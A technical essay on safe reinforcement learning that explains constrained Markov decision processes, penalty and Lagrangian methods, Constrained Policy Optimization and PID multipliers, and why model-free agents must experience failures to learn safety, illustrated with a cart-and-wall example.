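# Why safe reinforcement learning has relied on failures during exploration, and the case for analysing safety before deployment

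## What does "safe" mean for an agent that learns by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The program tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that scored well. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, data-centre cooling and health care, and they now use it to train language models too. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers uses from drone networks to reasoning models and treats safety as a standard topic. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that deals with harm, and the word "safe" covers several different requirements.

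The terms used here mostly follow the *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook. The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of the environment, chooses an *action*, and receives a *reward* (a single number) along with the next state. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may be a lookup table or a neural network, and it may assign probabilities to several actions instead of picking one. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a game or a trip through a maze, after which the environment resets. The agent aims to maximise the total reward it can expect, so an action that earns no reward now may still be right if it leads to more reward later.

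*Exploration* means trying actions whose results are not yet known. The agent cannot find out whether an action is good or bad without trying it, and where chance affects the result, it has to try the same action many times before the average is reliable. A bad trial can lose a chess program the game, but for many other machines the consequences are more serious.

The usual mathematical form is the Markov decision process. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write it as a tuple

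$$M = (S, A, R, P, \rho_0, \gamma),$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $R$ the reward function, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\rho_0$ the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$ a discount factor of at most 1 that shrinks rewards further in the future. "Markov" stands for an assumption: the state holds everything about the past that matters for what comes next. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, call this a restriction on the state, and designers have to respect it when they decide what the agent observes.

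As an example, a cart on a straight track is $d$ metres from a wall and moving towards it at $v$ metres per second. At every step, the agent controlling the cart can speed up or brake at 2 m/s². The state is the pair $(d, v)$. It includes speed because the cart can stop within five metres at walking pace but not at a sprint. The agent loses one point for every second until the cart stands still at a mark just short of the wall, so quicker trips score better. Each trip is one episode, and a failure means reaching the wall while still moving. Before training, the agent has no information that the wall is solid or that braking takes time.

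### Safe at the end, or safe all the way

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined the field as learning policies that perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Under this definition, "safe" could mean only that the policy stops the cart short of the wall once training ends, or it could also mean that the cart never hits the wall during training, even at the start, when the policy is close to random.

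Anyone who trains the cart in software and ships only the final policy can settle for the weaker demand, that the final policy be safe. García and Fernández agree that the choice of exploration strategy matters little for safety if only the finished policy counts. On a physical track, however, the real cart runs every trial. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) want robots to be safe both during learning and afterwards, partly because failures during learning break expensive hardware.

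Xu and colleagues formalise the distinction using the sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_K$ that training produces, one for each update. "Safe deployment" applies the safety constraint only to the final, optimised policy, while "safe exploration" applies it to every policy in the sequence. If the constraint is a limit on average harm, each policy may still do some harm. Requiring every *action* during training to be safe is stricter. Papers use "safe exploration" for both requirements, so it helps to check which one a given paper means.

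In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) object that standard algorithms do not guarantee safety during training or afterwards. They prove that, with high probability, every policy their method passes through stays close to satisfying the constraint, provided the initial policy satisfied it. This improves on methods that guarantee safety only at the end of training. But the constraint may be that the chance of a collision per episode is at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 5 per cent and the cart makes 1,000 practice trips between updates (figures chosen for illustration), the constraint allows about 50 collisions per update.

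### A limit per episode or a rule for every state

Safety needs separate treatment only when an unsafe policy can earn more reward than any policy that respects the constraint. Xu and colleagues call such a policy "tempting". If no tempting policy exists, the agent can maximise reward and ignore safety. The cart has many tempting policies, because braking late saves time.

The commonest way to rule them out gives the agent a second number, a *cost* $c$, whenever it does something unsafe, and caps the total it may expect over an episode. (A Markov decision process with such a cap is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP.) The alternative is a rule that must hold at each step. Side by side:

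$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le \xi \qquad\text{against}\qquad c(s_t, a_t) \le \xi \ \text{ at every } t, \text{ with probability } 1.$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations in use, and these two are near opposite ends of the list.

Suppose the cart incurs a cost of 1 for hitting the wall, and its expected cost is capped at 0.05 per trip. A policy with some randomness might stop perfectly on 24 trips out of 25 and on the other keep speeding up until it hits the wall. Its expected cost is 1/25, or 0.04, so it meets the limit even though it breaks the rule "never hit the wall" about once in every 25 trips. The optimisation has worked correctly, because the agent has satisfied the condition its designers wrote down.

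Expected cost also blurs how harm is spread. Suppose the last half-metre before the wall is off limits and each time step spent there costs 1. One policy strays into the strip for a single step on every trip. Another keeps out on 99 trips and then sits in the strip for 100 steps on the hundredth. Both have an expected cost of 1 per trip, yet the chance of a breach on any given trip is 100 per cent for the one and 1 per cent for the other. This is why Mestres and colleagues insist that a cap on expected cost and a cap on the probability of collision are not equivalent. They are related, though. Wachi and colleagues use the inequality

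$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe state in the episode}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe states in the episode}],$$

so a tight enough cap on the expected count does bound the probability. It may do so very wastefully, as the second policy illustrates.

The difference disappears when the cap is exactly zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means the cost at every step is zero with probability 1. A designer can always specify this constraint, but an agent may not be able to learn to satisfy it without first incurring some cost.

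Rules that apply to every state suit tasks where a single breach can cause harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the examples of a minimum distance from obstacles and a maximum drug dose at each administration. A safe average dose does not protect a patient from a single overdose. The survey also explains that such rules are much harder to handle because the policy must stay inside the safe region at every step, whatever random events occur. Xu and colleagues likewise call the stricter formulations more challenging and less studied, and their survey assumes by default the lenient combination, a per-episode limit on the finished policy.

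### Three grades of assurance

Methods differ in how strongly they guarantee safety, however the requirement is worded. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of guarantee, and Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the assumptions behind each.

*Soft constraints* encourage safety without guaranteeing it. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward or caps the expected cost as above. Brunke and colleagues put both approaches in the lowest grade. Their advantage is that they need no explicit model of the environment, because the agent learns safety from experience. For the same reason, the agent is free to visit any state and take any action, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that it can be unsafe during training, especially early on. They consider such methods suited to settings where an unsafe action does no major damage.

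*Probabilistic guarantees* promise that violations are unlikely. With $c \le 0$ now standing for "requirement met", the condition at each step is

$$\Pr\big(c(s_t, a_t) \le 0\big) \ge p.$$

Here the designer needs a probabilistic model of the system, either given in advance or fitted to data, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that model. Small risks at each step also accumulate over an episode: if a requirement holds with probability 0.999 at each step and errors are independent, the chance of 1,000 steps with no violations is $0.999^{1000}$, about 37 per cent. Mestres and colleagues avoid this by defining the probability over the whole trajectory.

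*Hard guarantees* are proofs that no violation can occur, at any step, under stated assumptions. The central assumption is that the model is *conformant*, meaning that its predicted range of outcomes contains everything the real system can do. A conformant model can be crude. If a cart brakes at 2 m/s², a model that allows for anything between 1.8 and 2.2 is enough. If the track gets wet and the brakes manage only 1.7, the model no longer conforms, and a proof based on it no longer applies to the cart. Brunke and colleagues note that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the problem statement, so even hard guarantees are conditional. Krasowski and colleagues add that practitioners often weaken the specification too, for instance by not holding the agent responsible for collisions that other road users make inevitable.

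The strength of a safety guarantee is independent of when it applies. One can train a policy without safeguards and then prove it safe, which gives a hard guarantee for deployment but none for training. Krasowski and colleagues exclude such work from what they call provably safe reinforcement learning, which must be safe in both phases.

### From risk to safe exploration

Researchers in the field began to address danger in the 1990s under the name of risk, which at first had little to do with damage. Heger's *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994) proposed judging policies by their worst result instead of their average. In Heger's example, reproduced by García and Fernández, one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another returns 310 in both cases, leaving aside a small term common to both policies. The standard criterion favours the first policy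 because its expected return is one point higher, while Heger's version of the learning algorithm chooses the second. García and Fernández also report later tests by Chris Gaskett, who found the worst-case approach so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

Risk in this sense comes from chance, but a cart can hit a wall with no chance involved. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that in a deterministic world, the earlier risk methods reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning. The group worked at Siemens and had industrial plants in mind, where an exploring agent could wreck the equipment. They called a transition *fatal* if its reward falls below a set threshold, and a state *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee to avoid a fatal transition. A *critical* state does have such a policy, but at least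 one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. The remaining states are *safe*.

The useful idea here is the supercritical state, where nothing bad has happened yet and it is already too late. For the cart, that means rolling along undamaged, some way from the wall, too fast to stop. (Later work calls the states from which escape remains possible the safe set.)

Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simplified gas turbine in which more fuel gives more power but also feeds a damaging hum in the combustion chamber. At each step the hum is multiplied by twice the fuel level, so it grows whenever fuel is above one half, and the controller can change the fuel by only 0.05 per step. A reward below −1 counts as fatal. If the turbine starts at fuel 0.9 and hum 1, and the controller cuts fuel at every step, the first reward is about 2.8, more than double the optimal policy's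 average of 1.166, but the reward still drops below −1 on the sixth step. An agent that judged danger by its current reward would have mistaken a state that leads to failure for one of the best available.

Their remedy was to estimate, before each action, the lowest reward that would follow if a fallback policy took over afterwards, and to explore outwards from states already known to be safe. In two experiments the agent never crossed the threshold, and it gathered enough data to learn policies that averaged between 1.132 and 1.166. Both experiments relied on outside help for the fallback policy. One used a ready-made safe controller, and in the other the agent learned its fallback from 324 transitions recorded from a teacher.

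In 2015, García and Fernández sorted this work into two groups, a division that is still used. Some methods change the *objective*: they replace expected return with the worst case, add a penalty for risk, or add constraints. Others leave the objective alone and change the *exploration*, either by bringing in outside knowledge (initial examples, demonstrations, a teacher who gives advice) or by using a measure of risk to guide it. García and Fernández admit that the groups overlap, since an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. Even so, the work of Hans and colleagues clearly belongs in the exploration group.

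Most later work on safe reinforcement learning instead treats safety as a soft constraint, according to Krasowski and colleagues. Wachi and colleagues count the cap on expected total cost among the most popular formulations. It is popular in large part because it has the same mathematical form as the reward objective, so existing algorithms need only modest changes, and because it doesn't require a model of the danger. García and Fernández had already noted in their survey that constraints of this kind do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

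## How does an agent learn safety from penalties?

The simplest way to teach an agent to avoid harm is to take points off whenever it causes some. If $r$ is the reward for a step and $c$ is its cost (say 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other), the agent maximises the total of

$$r - \lambda c,$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty that the designer fixes before training. The result is just another reward, so any standard algorithm can work with it.

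*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) identifies two problems with using penalties to teach an agent safety. First, a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the degree of safety they want. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not require the policies the agent uses during training to be safe.

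The cart shows why the right penalty is hard to guess. Suppose it can brake early or late. Braking late earns 2 points more per trip on average, but the cart hits the wall on one trip in ten. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per collision, late braking is worth $2 - 0.1\lambda$ more than early braking, so the two tie at $\lambda = 20$. At 19 the trained cart crashes on 10 per cent of its trips, and at 21 it never crashes. A designer willing to accept crashes on 5 per cent of trips has no penalty that reliably produces that rate. If the cart had many braking points to choose from, collisions would fall more gradually as the penalty rose. But to pick a penalty, the designer would still need to know how much each braking point earns and how often it leads to a collision, which only the trials reveal.

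Experiments show similar jumps. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalised for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot pursued reward and left the safe zone very often. With a penalty of 5, it mostly stayed inside the zone but never learned to earn any reward.

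A penalty that works for one robot also tends to fail for another. According to *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), tasks where the agent can earn a lot of reward need a larger penalty than tasks where it can earn little. The same problem arises within a single training run, since an agent earns more reward as it improves. A penalty large enough for the end of training may outweigh the small rewards the agent earns at the start, so it learns only to avoid the penalty.

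### A limit instead of a price

Designers usually know what level of harm they would accept, even if they have no idea what penalty would produce it. A constrained Markov decision process lets them state that level directly. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a single controller with several aims, such as short delays and high throughput, and optimised one of them subject to inequality constraints on the others. In safe reinforcement learning there are usually two quantities, expected total reward $J_r$ and expected total cost $J_c$, and the problem is

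$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $d$ is the limit. With the cart's earlier limit of 0.05 collisions per trip, the best policy brakes late on a randomly chosen half of the trips and earns an average of 1 point more per trip than always braking early.

Ray and colleagues make a broader case for constraints. Safety engineers already think in terms of hazards to avoid, which a constraint expresses more naturally than a trade-off does. Past a certain point, reducing cost further tends not to make the system meaningfully safer. A limit can be set at that point, whereas a fixed penalty keeps pushing the agent to reduce cost. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that a cost function will carry over to new tasks more easily than a reward function. A rule against striking people applies whatever a factory robot is building, while the reward for assembling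 one product is of little use for another.

They also consider the objection that constraints may only move the problem of specifying what people want. Someone has to write the cost function, and a mistake there can make an agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward can. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. That seems right, but the designer still depends on the cost function to mark every kind of harm that matters.

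### A price that adjusts itself

For a small problem with a known model, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. Neural networks need another route, and the usual one brings back the penalty but lets the algorithm set it. Define

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and consider

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\pi, \lambda).$$

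The inner minimum enforces the limit. If a policy's cost is above $d$, the bracket is positive, and increasing $\lambda$ drives $L$ towards minus infinity. If the cost is at or below $d$, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the plain reward. The outer maximisation therefore never selects a policy that breaks the limit, and it chooses among the rest by reward alone, which makes it equivalent to the original constrained problem.

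Training reverses the order of the two steps. For any fixed $\lambda$, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $r - \lambda c$, and the algorithm then searches for the right $\lambda$. Swapping a maximum and a minimum can change the answer, but *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that, at least in principle, it does not do so in constrained reinforcement learning.

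The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c - d)$. Minimising $L$ means stepping against that slope, which gives the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is now a price on cost. It rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it.

Take $d = 25$, the limit Ray and colleagues used for episodes of 1,000 steps, with $\eta = 0.02$ and a penalty weight that starts at zero. Suppose the agent's average cost per episode is 60, 45, 30 and 22 over four rounds of training.

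| Round | Measured cost | Excess over 25 | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 45 | +20 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 30 | +5 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 22 | −3 | 1.14 |

During the first round, the agent receives no penalty for unsafe steps. The penalty per unsafe step rises to 0.70 only after the agent has exceeded the limit by 35 unsafe steps per episode, and every later increase also follows a breach of the limit. If each round has 30 episodes, the batch size Ray and colleagues used for their simpler robots, the agent takes 4,710 unsafe steps over the four rounds, while the limit allows 3,000.

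Starting with a high penalty multiplier can keep an agent within its safety limit, but it can also reduce the reward substantially, as Achiam and colleagues found when they tried a starting value of 1,000 on their simplest robot. A high starting value also does not guarantee safety later in training, because the multiplier falls while the agent stays within the limit, and the agent may then learn something new. Their four-legged robot, trained with an adjustable multiplier, stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough to prevent a violation.

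The multiplier adjusts slowly partly by design. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, the agent's value estimates change fastest, its policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. Proofs that such methods converge have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the agent may therefore go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

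Even at the right value, the multiplier may not determine a single policy. In the cart example that value is 20, where braking late and braking early score equally. The agent always brakes late when the multiplier is slightly below 20 and never does when it is slightly above, and the updates keep moving the multiplier back and forth across 20. The average crash rate over training can then meet the limit of 0.05 while half the individual policies crash twice as often as allowed. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this switching by giving the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and continuing to adjust the multiplier while the agent acts.

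### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training, including the early ones, to stay near the limit. Checking whether a changed policy meets the limit would normally mean running it, which is risky. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), instead predicts the new policy's cost from data the current policy has already produced.

The prediction relies on the *cost advantage* $A_c(s,a)$. This is the extra cost to expect if the agent takes action $a$ once in state $s$ and then returns to the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. For a current policy $\pi_k$ and a candidate $\pi$, the predicted cost is

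$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{\,s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big].$$

This average uses the candidate's actions but the states visited by the current policy. A cart that brakes later will spend more time near the wall than it did in the old data, so the prediction is accurate only if the two policies behave almost alike.

CPO therefore restricts each update to a *trust region*, the set of policies whose average divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they differ.) Inside this small region the algorithm treats reward and cost as straight-line functions of the policy's parameters. If $x$ is the change in the parameters, it solves

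$$\max_x \; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}Hx \le \delta,$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of reward and cost, and $H$ describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes with its parameters. With a limit of 25 and a current cost of 22, the update may raise the predicted cost by up to 3. With a current cost of 30, it must lower it by at least 5. CPO works out a new multiplier for each of these small problems, so it has no old price that can lag behind. Before accepting the step it checks the predictions against the sampled data and shortens the step if they fail.

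If the current cost is 60, the trust region may contain no policy that lowers it by 35. In that case, CPO takes a recovery step that leaves out reward and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers cost fastest, as far as the trust region allows.

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far an update can overshoot when the constrained step has a solution:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

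Here $\epsilon$ is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The guarantee is valid but loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, values chosen for illustration, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$, while an agent that is unsafe at every step accumulates a discounted cost of only 100. With a limit of 25, the bound therefore exceeds the maximum possible cost unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.05. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that would respect the limit exactly if the initial policy does, but they did not adopt it because its steps would be too small to be practical.

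The bound also assumes that the algorithm knows the true slopes and the true current cost, but in practice it estimates them from a batch of trials. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 7. The true cost could then easily be 29 when the measured cost is 22, and CPO would allow the cost to rise when it should require a cut. To leave room for error, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

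In simulations by Achiam and colleagues, with agents ranging from a point that slides on a plane to a simple humanoid, CPO kept cost close to the limit, while the adjustable multiplier often overcorrected or undercorrected. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, later found the reverse on the harder tasks of their Safety Gym benchmark. Approximation errors kept CPO above the limit on almost all of these tasks, while plain multipliers kept cost roughly at the limit. Their version of CPO left out the learned safety margin, which may account for some of the difference. Researchers are still developing the approach, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same predictions and trust region as CPO.

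### Correcting the overshoot

Plain multipliers had done better than expected, so it made sense to improve how they are updated. Stooke and colleagues noticed that the standard update is an *integral controller*, a device from control engineering that responds to the running total of past errors. Such controllers tend to overshoot. The multiplier grows for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit, and the multiplier slowly shrinks until the agent pursues reward and breaks the limit again. In one of their runs, the cost and the multiplier oscillated this way throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

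Their remedy adds the other two terms of a standard PID controller (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative):

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

$\Delta$ is the current excess $J_c - d$, and $I$ is the running total of excesses, never allowed below zero. $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary update.

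The proportional term makes the penalty weight respond to the current cost as well as past costs. For the four measured costs in the table, keeping $K_I = 0.02$ and adding $K_P = 0.02$ changes the weights from 0.70, 1.10, 1.20, 1.14 to 1.40, 1.50, 1.30, 1.08. The weight is twice as high after the first bad round and is already falling in the third, when the cost is nearly back to the limit. In a real run, the higher weight would also change the later costs. The derivative term can act even earlier, because it raises the weight when the cost is climbing but has not yet reached the limit.

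In simulated robot tasks, Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control damped the oscillations and the derivative term could remove the overshoot. A much faster integral term also removed the oscillations, but the agent then alternated between optimising almost only for reward and almost only for cost, and it earned less reward. The PID version is therefore a better way to follow a limit, but it can react only after a cost has been measured, so it cannot react in the first round.

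Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID multipliers depend heavily on hand-tuned settings that seldom transfer between tasks. They add a running estimate of whatever is disturbing the cost and show that the plain and PID updates are special cases of their rule. They report up to 74 per cent fewer violations. Their method also replaces the fixed limit $d$ with a temporary one, which starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly towards $d$. An agent that starts far above $d$ is therefore explicitly allowed to stay above it for a while, because forcing the cost down at once makes training unstable.

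Another weakness of a single multiplier is that it penalises cost at the same rate in open space as beside a hazard. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, say that this tends to make the agent too timid in open space and too bold near hazards. They train a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. However, a high multiplier at a hazard also raises the multipliers of safe states nearby, and the network can forget a hazard that the agent has stopped visiting. To steady the training, they add a term that grows with the square of the violation and responds immediately, while the multiplier takes longer to adjust. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that a similar term damped the oscillations for policies built on diffusion models,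 which are best known for generating images.

### How close do trained agents come to the limit?

Most papers test a new multiplier at one or two limits against a few other methods. Spoor and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on eight standard simulated tasks, four in which a robot navigates around hazards and four in which it must run fast without exceeding a speed limit. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed penalties between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per penalty, to map how much reward an agent can earn at each level of cost. They then set two cost limits per task and compared the best fixed penalty with the ordinary update and a PID update. In total, they did 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

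No method won consistently, and the ranking changed with the limit even within a single task. On a navigation task with a limit of 10, the ordinary update ended at an average cost of 9.06 and the PID update at 27.47. On another, with a limit of 25, the ordinary update ended slightly over the limit at 26.73 and the PID update just under it at 24.85. Over the last 5 per cent of training, average cost exceeded the limit in 4 of 16 combinations of task and limit with the ordinary update, 7 with the PID update and 7 with the best fixed penalty. Many of these misses were small, but the fixed penalties missed in nearly half the combinations even though they came from a sweep of 250 runs per task, which gives much more information than a designer normally has.

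Costs also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On one speed task with a limit of 25, the PID update averaged a cost of 16.76 with a standard deviation of 28.28, so some runs must have ended far above the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. They tested only one PID setting, with the derivative term switched off, so their results show little about what careful tuning could achieve, though they suggest that the method needs it.

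### Aiming for zero

A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode makes sense for wear on a gearbox, but not for collisions with people. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets the limit to zero, which causes problems for both standard approaches. With $d = 0$, the term $J_c - d$ can never be negative, so an ordinary multiplier can never decrease. The outcome then depends on the multiplier's starting value and how fast it rises.

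CPO can fail in a different way, by keeping an agent from a reward it could reach safely. Suppose an agent is at a doorway and the reward is in the room beyond, where one of the two available actions is unsafe. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. But an untrained agent sometimes takes the unsafe one, so the fastest way to lower cost at that point is to enter less often. Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO never increases the probability of entering in problems of this kind. An agent that enters 30 per cent of the time before training can therefore never earn more than 30 per cent of the best reward.

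Wagner and colleagues' method requires a smaller cost reduction at each step than CPO does. It calculates the largest reduction possible within the trust region and requires the update to achieve a fixed fraction of it, three quarters in the experiments. If the cost is 20 and the best reachable policy would bring it to 12, the update must bring it to 14 or below, and can otherwise aim for higher reward. With a fraction of 1, the method is the same as CPO. For problems with finitely many states, they prove that an idealised version with a fraction below 1 converges to zero cost wherever that is achievable, and to the highest reward compatible with it.

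Wagner and colleagues trained their agent on seven simulated tasks, five times each for 20 million steps, and compared it with ten earlier methods that also had a cost limit of zero. Near the end of training, 98 to 100 per cent of its episodes on the three easiest tasks were free of violations. On the two hardest, in which a robot drives to a series of goals through dense hazards, this fell to 68 and 66 per cent. CPO was safer on those two tasks, at 86 and 82 per cent, but its average reward was negative, so it had more or less stopped doing the task. Wagner and colleagues' agent still broke the rule in about a third of episodes there, far from the goal of zero cost, and they recommend adding safeguards at deployment. They do not address safety during training, because they assume that training happens in simulation or somewhere else where violations do no damage.

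### Why the approach is popular anyway

The approach has a mixed record of meeting limits, but it is easy to implement. Stooke and colleagues call the adjustable multiplier a workhorse. It adds one number and one line of arithmetic to an existing algorithm, and Spoor and colleagues note that it can be added to any standard one.

This approach also works on problems too large for exact methods. The humanoid that Achiam and colleagues trained had a state of 102 numbers and a policy with thousands of parameters, and the algorithm handled it in the same way as the sliding point. Success isn't guaranteed at that scale, however. In Safety Gym, the constrained methods could be applied to a four-legged robot, but they struggled to get it to walk safely at all.

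Above all, penalty methods don't require a model of how the system moves. The humanoid's simulator contained equations of motion, but the learning algorithm did not use them. An engineer has to know how hard the cart brakes to compute in advance the speeds and distances from which it can still stop. Training the cart with a multiplier instead requires a limit and a way to detect collisions, such as a bump sensor on the front.

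## Why does learning this way need failures?

A bump sensor on the cart reads zero both ten metres from the wall and a moment before a crash. The default cost in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym works the same way, so until the agent has done some harm, its cost data look exactly as they would in a world with no hazards.

This leaves the learning algorithm with nothing to work on. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the agent makes $N$ trips, records the total cost $C_i$ of each one, and estimates how expected cost changes with the policy's parameters $\theta$:

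$$\widehat{\nabla J_c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

The inner sum is the direction that would make the actions of trip $i$ more likely. The update moves the policy against that direction in proportion to $C_i$, so a trip with $C_i = 0$ has no effect. If no trip ended in a collision, the estimate is zero and the update does not steer the policy away from the wall. A cart that crashes on one trip in a hundred will complete a batch of 30 trips without crashing about 74 per cent of the time ($0.99^{30}$). More refined methods replace $C_i$ with predictions of cost, which the agent has to learn from the same data.

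Ray and colleagues conclude that on their benchmark, standard model-free agents, which learn from outcomes without building a model of the environment, "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". This applies to agents without a replay buffer, a store of past experience for reuse. These agents discard each batch of experience after the update, so they need new crashes to retain what they learned. A buffer lets an agent learn from the same crash many times, and a learned model may let it predict crashes it hasn't had, but neither helps before the first crash.

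A designer can supply a warning by making the cost rise as the cart nears the wall, but only if the designer already knows that the wall is dangerous and that distance is what matters.

### Two buttons

The difficulty extends beyond one family of algorithms. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons that look alike. One opens a door and the other destroys the agent, and the agent has no prior knowledge of which is which.

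Say it presses the left button with probability $p$. If the left button is the fatal one, the agent dies with probability $p$, and if the right one is fatal, it dies with probability $1-p$. The two numbers add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. If a fair coin decided which button to wire up, the overall chance of death is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $p$ is. The choice of algorithm affects only $p$, because the agent has no data until it has pressed something. A larger network or a stricter cost limit makes no difference.

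An agent that survives knows from then on which button is safe. If it meets a new pair of buttons in every room, and no room gives any information about the next, its chance of getting through ten rooms is 1 in 1,024. If the fatal button is always on the same side, the chance rises to 1 in 2, because surviving the first room shows which side is safe in the others. But the agent benefits from that pattern only if it assumes that the rooms are alike, and that assumption is itself prior knowledge.

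### Heaven or Hell

Learning theorists usually measure an agent by its *regret*, the gap between the reward it collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. An agent has learned successfully if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps $T$ grows.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to permanently high reward, another leads to permanently low reward, and the agent can't tell which is which. Compared with the two buttons, this adds a reason to take the risk, because an agent that avoids untried actions may miss Heaven. But an agent that tries them may end up in Hell. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calls the problem hopeless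 for an agent that can learn only by trying actions directly.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which the loss is easy to calculate. The agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it enters a trap state and earns 0 forever. In another environment, the roles of $a$ and $b$ are swapped. However the agent chooses its first action, it falls into the trap with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two environments, and from then on it loses 1 per step relative to the best policy. Its expected regret over $T$ steps in that environment is therefore at least $T/2$, which is linear in $T$.

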